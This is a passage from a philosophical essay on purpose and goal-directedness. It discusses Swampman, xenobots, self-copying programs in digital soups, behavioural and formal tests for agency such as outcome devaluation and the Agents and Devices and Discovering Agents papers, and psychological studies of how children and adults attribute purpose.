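On the selected-effect view, Swampman's heart pumps blood, but pumping blood is not its function, because no earlier heart's pumping explains why it exists. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan says that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If its brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking. She also denies that Swampman thinks, so presumably it has no desires either. Garson's version of the view also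 counts selection among neurons within a lifetime, so Swampman's brain could acquire functions as it learned, but a function for the heart would require descendants.

If purpose comes from self-maintenance, Swampman's heart has a function almost at once. Lightning made the heart, but within minutes it stays alive only by pumping blood to the body that sustains it. Swampman's thirst has a purpose for similar reasons. The account is harder to apply to its reproductive organs. If these get their function from serving an organization that extends over several generations, they seem to have none yet, because Swampman is the first of its line.

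Someone who looks for goals in present behaviour can say that Swampman has them from the start, because it will walk round a fallen tree that blocks its way home. Levin and Resnik want to describe what all active agents have in common, whatever their origin, so it should not matter to them that lightning created Swampman.

But Swampman's behaviour may not settle exactly what it wants. Suppose it greets a woman in the garden as Davidson's wife, but she is the wife's sister, and Swampman never finds out. Millikan asks what makes this a mistake. We could say it is a mistake because Swampman would have told the two women apart in better light, but Swampman would also have failed to recognise the wife in a good disguise. As with Amos the mouse, Millikan thinks that only history can determine which conditions count. This is a serious problem for the claim that Swampman wants to see one particular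 woman, but much less of a problem for thirst, which any drinkable water would satisfy.

### Does an imaginary case count against a theory?

Millikan and Karen Neander deny that a theory of functions has to respect many people's feeling that Swampman's heart is obviously for pumping blood. According to Millikan, Neander argues that biologists define a species in a way that excludes Swampman from ours, and that philosophers have no business changing the definition. Millikan agrees about the biology but worries that this leaves only a dispute about words, so she wants to know what depends on the definition.

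She answers that sciences study "real kinds", groups whose members are alike in many ways for a good reason, so that we can learn about some by examining others. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful variants. Swampman and Davidson also belong to a real kind, since they have the same inner structure, but this kind doesn't include the rest of us. We can infer that Swampman salivates from the fact that humans do, but only because the story makes it a copy of a human, since nothing in nature connects the two facts. Creatures assembled by chance would not form a kind of their own either, because there could be a continuous series of them from people to starfish and the Eiffel Tower.

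In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau defends teleosemantics, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on its function. He says that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection" to it. If the theory is a scientific discovery about representation, like the discovery that water is H₂O, then an imaginary exception does not refute it.

Peter Schulte has questioned the comparison with water. Being made of H₂O explains how water behaves, but the history of a mental state doesn't seem to explain what it does now, because the same state in Swampman would do the same things. The same seems true of hearts, since muscle moves the blood in both Davidson and Swampman. A defender could answer that ancestry instead explains why there are billions of hearts built in much the same way.

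Other critics say that the story is incoherent or physically impossible. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, argue that the story ignores its own premise that Swampman appears suddenly, in a different place from Davidson. Millikan reports a biologist's objection that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't be made just by throwing their components together, because the components won't stick.

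An impossible case like Swampman can still help us find out what an explanation depends on. Without Davidson's history, we can explain how blood reaches Swampman's feet, but not why he has a heart. This seems to show that only some explanations of the heart need history, though it doesn't settle which of them the word "function" applies to.

Millikan and Neander are probably right that our intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence. But their reply works partly because nothing like Swampman exists. If working bodies often formed by chance, biologists would have much less reason to tie functions to ancestry. Real systems that do things selection never favoured them for doing are therefore a better test.

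### Xenobots and anthrobots

In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described the first xenobots, small living constructs named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. They began with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that built simulated bodies from blocks of passive and contracting tissue, discarded those that performed badly, and made altered copies of the rest. They then built some of the best designs by hand, letting cells from early frog embryos stick together and carving the clumps into shape under a microscope. Heart muscle cells pushed the bodies along the bottom of a dish. The xenobots were less than a millimetre wide and lived for a week or more on the yolk stored in their cells.

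Later xenobots needed no carving. The embryonic cells formed a ball and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that made the ball swim. If someone cut it, the wound closed within minutes.

In 2021 the same four researchers put a group of these balls, each containing about 3,000 cells, in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. The balls swam around and pushed loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls, which made more balls if the researchers supplied more loose cells. No new balls formed in dishes without xenobots. The process lasted at most two rounds until the researchers made the parents C-shaped, a design found by an evolutionary algorithm, which extended it to as many as four. But the offspring were round, so selection could not have built on the improvement.

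Anthrobots, which Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues reported in 2023, grow from cells that line the adult human windpipe. A single cell multiplies into a ball over about two weeks, and its cilia end up on the outside. Nobody carves the ball or edits its genes. When clusters of anthrobots settled on a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back across the gap within about three days.

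### New goals or old functions?

Xenobots make copies of themselves by swimming around and gathering loose cells, but frog skin never evolved to do this because it helped frogs leave more descendants. According to the selected-effect theory, making copies is therefore not a function of xenobots, unless their designers gave them that function. But selection did favour many of the abilities they use, such as moving fluid over a tadpole's skin with cilia, holding embryonic cells together and closing wounds. A xenobot may simply be what these abilities produce when the rest of the frog is missing.

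The copying seems better explained as a by-product of swimming than as a goal. When researchers stopped cilia from forming, the xenobots did not swim and found no other way to move. Xenobots also push inert particles into piles, much as a car heaps up fallen leaves when it drives through them, which suggests that they are not looking for cells. On the self-maintenance view, closing a wound has a function for the xenobot, but copying has none, just as a salmon's eggs have none for the salmon.

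A better test would be to place xenobots in a dish with loose cells on one side and beads of similar size on the other. If the xenobots moved towards the cells, rebuilt piles that someone had scattered, and stopped when a pile was big enough to develop, it would be much more reasonable to say that making copies was their goal.

We could also cut a piece out of a C-shaped xenobot. Frog skin seals wounds, and sticky cells tend to round up, so a sealed cut or a round ball would not be surprising. If the xenobot regrew the C after several different injuries, those old abilities would not be enough to explain it, because the C is not the normal shape of any frog tissue. Even then, evolutionary history might be part of the explanation. Levin and Resnik think that groups of cells can improvise new forms, and natural selection may have favoured a general ability to restore whatever shape the cells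 have, in which case the xenobot would be using an old ability to pursue a new goal.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, studied a system that started with no living cells and no evolved abilities. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in BFF, a very simple language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. Running a pair could change either half, because BFF programs can overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers used no fitness function, so they did not score or reward the programs.

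Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. In one run the researchers tagged every byte and traced the first copier to epoch 2,354. That copier could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a different family of copiers eventually took over.

A copier does not always survive. When the researchers put a handwritten copier into a random soup, copiers took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. When they started without one, copiers took over that quickly in three of 1,000 runs. Whether copiers appear also depends on the programming language. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction and in which the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long.

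Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, challenge this conclusion in *BFF* (2026). They built a detector that runs a program beside random partners and checks whether the program's copies can make further copies. The table shows how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one copier.

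| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Choosing every byte at random | 29 million |
| Making about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but also favouring a byte that helps line up the copy | 94,000 |

So random sampling can find copiers faster than the soup does, if somebody chooses a suitable mixture of bytes. Copiers still need to interact with other programs to spread. The result also makes it less certain when copying began in the 2024 run. Five million tests correspond to about 38 epochs in a soup of that size. Knierim and colleagues mainly used a different variant of BFF, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but copiers may well have appeared and died out before epoch 2,354.

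A copier found by random sampling is a little like Swampman, because it works as evolved copiers do but has no ancestors. Unlike Swampman, though, we can't dismiss it as imaginary. It may even belong to a real kind in Millikan's sense. If a language allows only a few short ways to copy, chance copiers will resemble one another for that reason, and we can learn about some by studying others.

### When would purpose begin?

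The five views would give different dates for the first purpose in the 2024 run:

| Source of purpose | When it would begin | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer** | Never | Copiers become common simply because they make more copiers |
| **Useful description** | Probably once copiers compete | Before that, we can just trace the code |
| **Natural selection** | Soon after the first successful copier | Later copies exist because earlier ones copied themselves |
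| **Self-maintenance** | Perhaps never | The programs don't maintain what they depend on |
| **Present behaviour** | With the first copier, at epoch 2,354 or earlier | It gets the same result with many different partners |

The entry for self-maintenance depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 system has a fixed interpreter, the software that runs the programs. The programs neither make nor repair it. But copiers overwrite damaged neighbours, so a defender of this view might say that the population maintains itself.

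The entry for present behaviour is also disputable. Producing a copy beside many different partners looks like plasticity, but a photocopier can print the same page on many different sheets of paper. The copier in the example from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues does not compare its copy with the original, so it has no obvious way to detect an error.

In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren (2013) sets a stricter standard than any of the five. He thinks ordinary natural selection produces only apparent goals, and that treating survival as a real goal assumes that existing is better than not existing. For him, real goals begin when organisms estimate their own fitness and mutate more when the estimate is low. In his simulations, such organisms drove competitors with a fixed mutation rate to extinction. The BFF programs had no such estimate, and the researchers set the background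 mutation rate. But it isn't clear why van Hateren's organisms escape his own objection, since we can still ask why high fitness is good for them.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also gave random programs a task, which was to evaluate a polynomial. The programs were 32 bytes long and ran on a simulated Z80 microprocessor. Those that evaluated the polynomial correctly had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another program, compared with 30% for the rest. All programs still had to copy themselves. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. A later type needed only a few bytes for copying, and its descendants evolved to solve the tasks too. According to the selected-effect theory, part of such a program has the function of evaluating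 a polynomial, even though the researchers chose the task.

The compact copiers also spread in runs without tasks, although more slowly. They spread there because mutations were less likely to break them, and their spare bytes were a by-product, as greyness was among the durable structures. In the runs with tasks, the spare bytes helped the copiers spread by leaving room for code that solved the polynomial. So on the selected-effect theory, leaving spare bytes could be a function of compact copying in a run with tasks and a side effect in a run without them, even if the copying code was the same.

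## Whether tests can tell a real goal from an observer's description

If a function depends on history, no test of a program's present behaviour can reveal it. A goal should be easier to find. If a rat presses a lever in order to get food, that is presumably a fact about the rat now, and we can try to detect it by changing something and watching what the rat does.

### Spoiling the food

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or out of habit when it sees the lever, regardless of the result. We can't tell which by watching, because the rat presses either way as long as the food keeps coming.

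The psychologists Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the difference, which psychologists now call outcome devaluation. It works as follows:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive another kind, which arrives whether or not they press.
2. The experimenters make the rats ill after they eat one of the foods, so that they come to dislike it. For some rats this is the food they pressed for, and for others it is the free food.
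3. The rats get another chance to press the lever, but now it delivers nothing.

Rats that had come to dislike the food they got from a lever pressed the lever less than the other group did. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite from illness can't explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test, because a rat that got the bad food again could have learned on the spot to stop pressing. To press less without that experience, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

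Not all rats do this. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which injections of lithium chloride put rats off their sugar pellets, but they went on pressing as much as rats that had not been ill. They pressed less only in a later test in which they received the pellets. Long training can produce such habits. Adams later found that rats pressed less if they had earned 100 rewards before the food became unattractive, but not if they had earned 500. Other researchers then turned a habit back into a goal-directed action by unexpectedly switching the rats to a different kind of pellet in the last training session.

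The method doesn't require illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour of drink they had worked for or another flavour, and each mouse was tested under both conditions. Mice with limited training pressed less after the flavour they had worked for.

These differences are hard to dismiss as projection. If we say that every one of these rats presses because it wants its pellets, we will wrongly predict that they all slow down when the pellets become disgusting. But the test reveals only one kind of goal. Pressing out of habit may still have the function of getting food, and a rat with the habit might well walk round an obstacle to reach the lever.

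### Must an animal know what its actions do?

Turning down a thermostat is a little like making warmth less attractive, and the heating stops. If we don't think thermostats want anything, a test for real goals must require more than sensitivity to the current value of a result. As Okasha explains, Dickinson also required an animal to be sensitive to the causal link between its action and the reward. For example, if pressing a lever stops producing food and pulling a chain starts producing it, a rat must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both requirements.

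Several critics, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think the requirement about causes is too strict, and Okasha agrees. He accepts that an animal probably has to be capable of some learning before we can say it acts on a desire. But he thinks it could act on a desire without being able to work out that a particular action would bring a particular result.

Okasha suggests a looser standard, which counts behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that we can't feasibly explain it without mentioning something like beliefs and desires. This standard is less likely to exclude simple animals unfairly, but it depends on which other explanations people have thought of, and they may not have thought of the right one yet.

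### A spider that seems to plan

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that make long detours to reach their prey. A spider first appears to scan the ground carefully, then sets off on a route on which it may lose sight of the prey. The spider looks very much as if it has worked out a plan.

Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments point to a simpler explanation than planning. The spider moves in whichever direction it sees horizontal lines, and this rule of thumb leads it along the most direct route. The planning explanation would have been wrong, and it might also have stopped people from looking for the rule.

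But the rule may not be the whole explanation. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported an experiment on fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, only one with prey inside. Water surrounded the tower, and a separate walkway led to each box. After climbing down, the spider could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the correct one. All fifteen species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. Spiders that reacted only to what was in front of them should not have managed this, so the spiders seem to have remembered something they saw from the tower. They may have remembered only a direction, which would be a very modest kind of planning.

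The spider uses horizontal lines to find its way to the prey, but this doesn't rule out that it is trying to get there.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between a simple rule and a goal into a calculation. By a "device" they mean something that responds directly to its inputs, for example by turning whenever there is a wall in front of it. An "agent" does whatever best achieves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

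P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and *D* is the same average for the devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device's moves depended only on its last move and the square in front of it.

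| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that it could have reached in 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The method tolerates inefficiency, and still classifies the triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed as an agent. But its classifications depend heavily on the hypotheses. In another result, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. This triangle was almost certainly an agent when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, but the device explanation was better when they didn't, although the path was the same. They accept this dependence, and describe the result as a subjective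 probability that reflects the observer's prior knowledge and biases.

They also don't claim to have found out what is going on inside an agent. One of their examples is a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo that can play well without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win. This is close to Dennett's idea of a real pattern.

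### Changing the effects of an action

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as effectively as if someone had chosen it for the job. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

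Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and the mouse slips the wrong way on 25% of its moves. By heading right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, heading right gets it the cheese only 30% of the time, and heading left 70%. A mouse that wants cheese should start heading left once it has learned about the new ice, but one that only has a habit of heading right should keep heading right.

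This is very close to Dickinson's requirement about causes, and it excludes the thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

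The rats that kept pressing for pellets they disliked seem to fit the same description. Their habit didn't respond to the change, much as the thermostat wouldn't, but the rats corrected it by learning once the pellets arrived, so we can attribute a goal to the rats though not to the habit.

### Scoring a mouse and a ball

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They allow for imperfect choices by using the level of competence that best predicts the system's behaviour.

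The calculation is simple for a mouse that chooses between two sides, one of which has food. If the mouse picks the food side a proportion *q* of the time, its score in bits is:

score = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

A mouse that chooses at random (*q* = 0.5) scores 0. One that picks the food side 80% of the time, as in MacDermott and colleagues' example, scores about 0.28 bits. At 90% the score is 0.53 bits, and at 100% it is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

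A mouse that picks the empty side 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give it a negative score instead. The score is also zero for any goal the system can't affect, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of sunshine, even on a sunny day.

A ball placed on a slope has two possible directions, up and down. It always goes down, and its direction affects how low it ends up. If we suppose the ball "wants" to be low, we predict its behaviour perfectly, so it scores a full bit. The ball therefore seems more goal-directed than a mouse that finds food nine times out of ten. Nagel had trouble excluding a marble in a bowl from the class of goal-directed systems, and measuring behaviour more precisely hasn't solved that problem.

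The score is so high because the measure compares the goal only with random guessing, not with other explanations. Orseau and colleagues do compare explanations for a falling stone. If we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curved path, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly.

We could also change what the ball's movement leads to. Suppose a lift at the bottom of the slope carries whatever arrives there to a shelf above the starting point. An animal that wanted to be low would eventually stop going down the slope, but the ball would roll into the lift every time. This looks like a good reason to say the ball doesn't want to be low.

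A different change gives a different answer. If we tilt the slope the other way, the route to a low place changes from left to right, and the ball changes direction. How we set up the model determines whether the ball has adapted to a change in the effects of its movement or just reacted to the slope beneath it, as it always does. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar complaint about Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires somebody to decide which variables describe events and which describe the rules connecting them. They show that the method finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another, although both have essentially the same causes and effects.

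Their own measure also depends on the choice of variables, so they treat a score as evidence about a goal and point out that a low score doesn't show there is none. In one simulation, a program moved around a grid towards a target. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the program's score for that target fell by half, from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural-logarithm units. The program was still making the best possible moves, but hitting a large target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it.

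### Is having a goal like having a velocity?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't avoid such choices. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they take it to require four things. They argue that each of these depends on a decision by the observer:

- **A boundary.** When a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
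- **Being the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball supplies the energy that knocks down a wall. Which things count as sources depends on which causes we include in the model.
- **A goal.** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C as wanting 20°C, or a rock as wanting to convince us that it is a rock. We need some principle to rule out silly goals.
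- **Adaptation.** A machine that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its fixed rule would have to change.

They call the whole set of decisions a "reference frame" and conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they admit they have no formal proof and no precise definition of a frame.

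The term comes from physics, where something can depend on a frame without being subjective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and 12 would be wrong in either frame. We can convert one figure into the other, and some facts are the same in both frames, such as whether she bumps into the conductor.

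In some of the examples about goals, too, the answer depends on which system we choose. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat plus its designers is. These statements don't conflict, because they are about different systems. Similarly, Samengo's gas seems to have a goal only if we leave out the demon that controls the door. But once we have chosen to study a rat, a lever and two foods, we don't decide whether the rat presses less when one of the foods becomes disgusting.

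But the comparison with velocity is weaker where Abel and colleagues discuss which goals are "meaningful". Two people can agree about the boundary, the causes and every movement of the rock, and still disagree about whether it has a goal. This is more like deciding whether 31 metres per second is fast than like choosing between the train and the ground, because they agree on the facts and differ over where to set the cut-off. Physicists also have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency.

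Abel and colleagues' argument seems to show that "does it have a goal?" is often incomplete until we choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good. Although they call the choice arbitrary, they also suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict and explain. That criterion would exclude the rock's supposed goal for the same reason that Dennett excluded the lectern's.

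### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular model fits a system.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure has limits, as some of their examples show. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching hard for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. This is a defect in a definition of having a goal, and it resembles the problem of people who searched for the Holy Grail, which may never have existed. It is less serious for a measure of the evidence for a goal, because we could put some cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does.

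They also imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This may well make the score impossible to calculate in practice. But the same is true of many objective quantities, and a mouse could want the cheese even if nobody could calculate the score.

A harder problem is that we can always describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese or just to stop being hungry. Outcome devaluation can separate some of these possibilities. If the mouse loses interest in the cheese after a large meal of grain, it probably wanted food in general, and if it ignores cheddar only after eating too much cheddar, its goal was more specific. We can't test every distinction, and in some cases there may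 be no fact about which the mouse wants. For example, nothing in the mouse distinguishes cheese from a perfect imitation. This makes the goal somewhat vague, but it can still be real.

An alternative is to look inside the system, as Rajcic and Søgaard did with artificial neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded inside such systems, partly because many different arrangements can do the same job. But the internal numbers determine how a network sorts things, so they must contain the information in some form. We could probably recover it by giving each network examples of both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. A network that sorts points into two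 groups also may not have a goal at all.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the problem of choosing variables especially clearly. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. With a flexible enough list of possible goals, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does.

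Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 study in which Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities, calculated how well it could perform a larger task with them, and compared this with its actual performance. If a task has two independent steps and a model can do each of them 90% of the time, it should complete the task about 81% of the time. If it manages only 50%, it isn't making full use of its abilities. Most of the models they tested fell short in this way. The method distinguishes being unable to reach a goal from not pursuing it, which a success rate alone can't do. But the experimenters chose the goal and told the model what it was, so a low score could mean either that the model had no goal or that it was pursuing a different one.

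## How reliably people judge purpose

People make most judgments about purpose just by looking at a thing and thinking that it is for something or trying to do something, not by running tests such as spoiling a rat's food or changing the effects of its actions. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1940s, and Okasha takes their findings as one reason to suspect that goals are a projection. Their experiments leave little doubt that people see purpose easily. It is harder to say how often people are wrong, because we can count mistakes only if we already know which things have a purpose.

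### Chasing triangles and jumping circles

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 women students a short silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a door. They then asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people, who chased and fought one another.

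The film shows how little it takes to suggest a goal, but it is a poor measure of how often people see purpose where there is none. Heider and Simmel arranged the movements, so a student who wrote that the big triangle was chasing the small one may have recognised what they intended. She may also have been describing the story, as people do with cartoons, without believing that triangles want anything.

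Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl measured accuracy more directly in 2009. Viewers watched a crowd of moving discs and had to say whether one was following another, which was true only on some trials. People did well when the pursuer headed almost straight for its target and much worse when it strayed from that line. In later work, Gao and colleagues showed people arrowheads that moved at random but always pointed at the same disc, and people saw a chase that wasn't there. So people can detect real pursuit, but they rely on cues that an experimenter can fake.

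Infants seem to use evidence of this kind too. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed babies a small circle that jumped over a block to reach a large circle. They then removed the block and showed the babies the same jump, now unnecessary, and a straight path to the large circle. The babies looked longer at the jump, although it was the more familiar movement, which suggests it surprised them. Babies who had earlier seen the circle jump with nothing in its way did not look longer at it.

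Looking time is indirect evidence and doesn't show exactly what a baby expected. But the second group's results count against the idea that babies ascribe goals to anything that moves. The first group apparently expected the circle to reach the same end by a new route, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity. Even if babies are projecting a goal onto the circle, they are responding to the right sort of evidence.

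### Why are the rocks pointy?

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked whether children would see a purpose even in things that don't behave as if they had a goal, such as rocks. She tested 48 American schoolchildren, 16 each from the first, second and fourth grades (average ages about seven, eight and ten), and 16 university students. She showed them pictures of prehistoric animals and of four non-living things: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone.

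For each picture, Kelemen offered a physical explanation and a purpose, and asked which made more sense. The physical explanation for the pointy rock was that bits of stuff had piled up for a long time. Half the participants heard that the rock was pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it, which would benefit the rock. The other half heard that it was pointy so that itchy animals could scratch themselves, which would benefit the animals. The table shows how often each group chose the purpose for the non-living things.

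| | Benefit to the thing itself | Benefit to others | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grade** | 78% | 63% | 71% |
| **Second grade** | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| **Fourth grade** | 44% | 69% | 57% |
| **Adults** | 13% | 9% | 11% |

Kelemen calls the children's tendency "promiscuous teleology", meaning that they attribute purpose to every kind of thing. She suggests it grows out of their early understanding of people's goals. A child who sees that people swim in rivers may conclude that rivers contain water so that people can swim. In a second study, Kelemen first explained how scientists think clouds form, to make clear that the study wasn't a game of make-believe. Only the fourth graders moved at all towards physical explanations.

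The gap between children and adults is too large to dismiss, even with 16 people in each group. It is less clear what the children believed, because guessing would have produced 50% and the fourth graders were not far above that. The physical explanation was also rather poor, since piling up bits of stuff might well produce a round heap. A child could therefore reject it without finding the alternative especially appealing.

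The wording of an explanation also affects whether children choose it. In 1992 Frank Keil found that second graders preferred to explain a plant's green color by a purpose, but an emerald's by a physical cause. The purpose he offered was that being green "helps there be more of them". Kelemen objected that we usually talk of helping living things, so the phrase itself might have put children off choosing that explanation for emeralds. She is probably right, but a different phrase could also make children more likely to choose a purpose.

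The pattern also appears outside the United States. Schachner and colleagues (2017) found it in Chinese children, though it weakened between first and fourth grade, and Chinese adults accepted purposes only where they were scientifically warranted. This is evidence against the idea that children learn the habit from religions that teach that God made the world. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, found that Romani adults in Romania with little schooling accepted purposes for natural things much as children do. This suggests that schooling restrains the tendency and that people don't outgrow it just by getting older.

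### Adults in a hurry

If schooling only restrains the tendency to see purpose where there is none, it might come back when educated people have no time to think. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked students to judge explanations either quickly or without time pressure. The hurried students accepted more false purposes, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They made no more mistakes than the others on control sentences such as "hills form because floodwater freezes".

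*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) reports the same test with physical scientists at leading American universities, who had 3.2 seconds for each sentence in the fast condition. The scientists accepted fewer false purposes than students or members of the public, but they too accepted more when hurried, while remaining accurate on the control sentences. They did no better than scholars in the humanities. Rottman and colleagues (2017) found that hurried adults in China also accepted more false purposes.

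Kelemen and her colleagues infer that people see purpose by default throughout their lives. On this view, even a physicist first thinks that the sun shines for the sake of life, and needs a moment to reject the idea. The inference depends on the control sentences, because if haste makes people worse at judging every kind of sentence, the results show only that people need time to judge sentences accurately.

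In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) repeated the experiment online with 171 adults. Participants judged 30 false purposes and 70 control sentences, either in about four seconds each or without a time limit. Time pressure again made people accept more false purposes. It raised the odds of acceptance by a factor of about 1.7, which would turn a 45% chance into about 58%. But it also raised errors on the control sentences from 10% to 20%, and it affected the two kinds of sentence about equally.

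This is not necessarily a refutation, because online workers paid by the task may hurry even without a time limit, and these participants had less practice than Kelemen's. However, the 2013 study excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the control sentences wrong. This removed people who weren't paying attention, but it also made it harder to detect whether haste harms accuracy in general.

The sentences may also have differed in another way. Warmth does nurture life, and a hurried reader could notice that and miss the false "because" before it. Freezing floodwater has no such obvious connection with hills. A better control would wrongly present one true statement as the physical cause of another, as in "rain falls because rivers run to the sea". If hurried people accepted these sentences just as readily, they would be misreading "because" rather than falling back on explanations by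 purpose.

### When knowledge is lost

Studying people with Alzheimer's disease is another way to look for a default preference for explanations based on purpose, since the disease damages knowledge acquired over a lifetime. Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006), in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, asked patients to choose between explanations, much as Kelemen had asked children. One question, also described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, was why there is rain. Unlike healthy adults, the patients tended to prefer the answer that mentioned the needs of plants and animals to the one about water condensing in clouds.

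The finding fits the idea that people naturally explain things in terms of purpose, and that the patients' knowledge had been holding this tendency back. A simpler explanation also fits. A patient who has forgotten how clouds form, but still knows that plants need water, has only one answer left that makes sense, and could choose it without any special inclination towards purpose.

Alzheimer's disease may also affect people's concept of what is alive. Zaitchik and Solomon, in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, found that most of the patients they tested counted some non-living things as alive, and half said this of things like cars and lamps. Many healthy old people said it of the sun or fire. Someone who thinks the sun is alive could easily think it shines for a reason, so the patients' answers about purpose might come from a mistake about what is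 alive.

### Does it look as if it would do the job?

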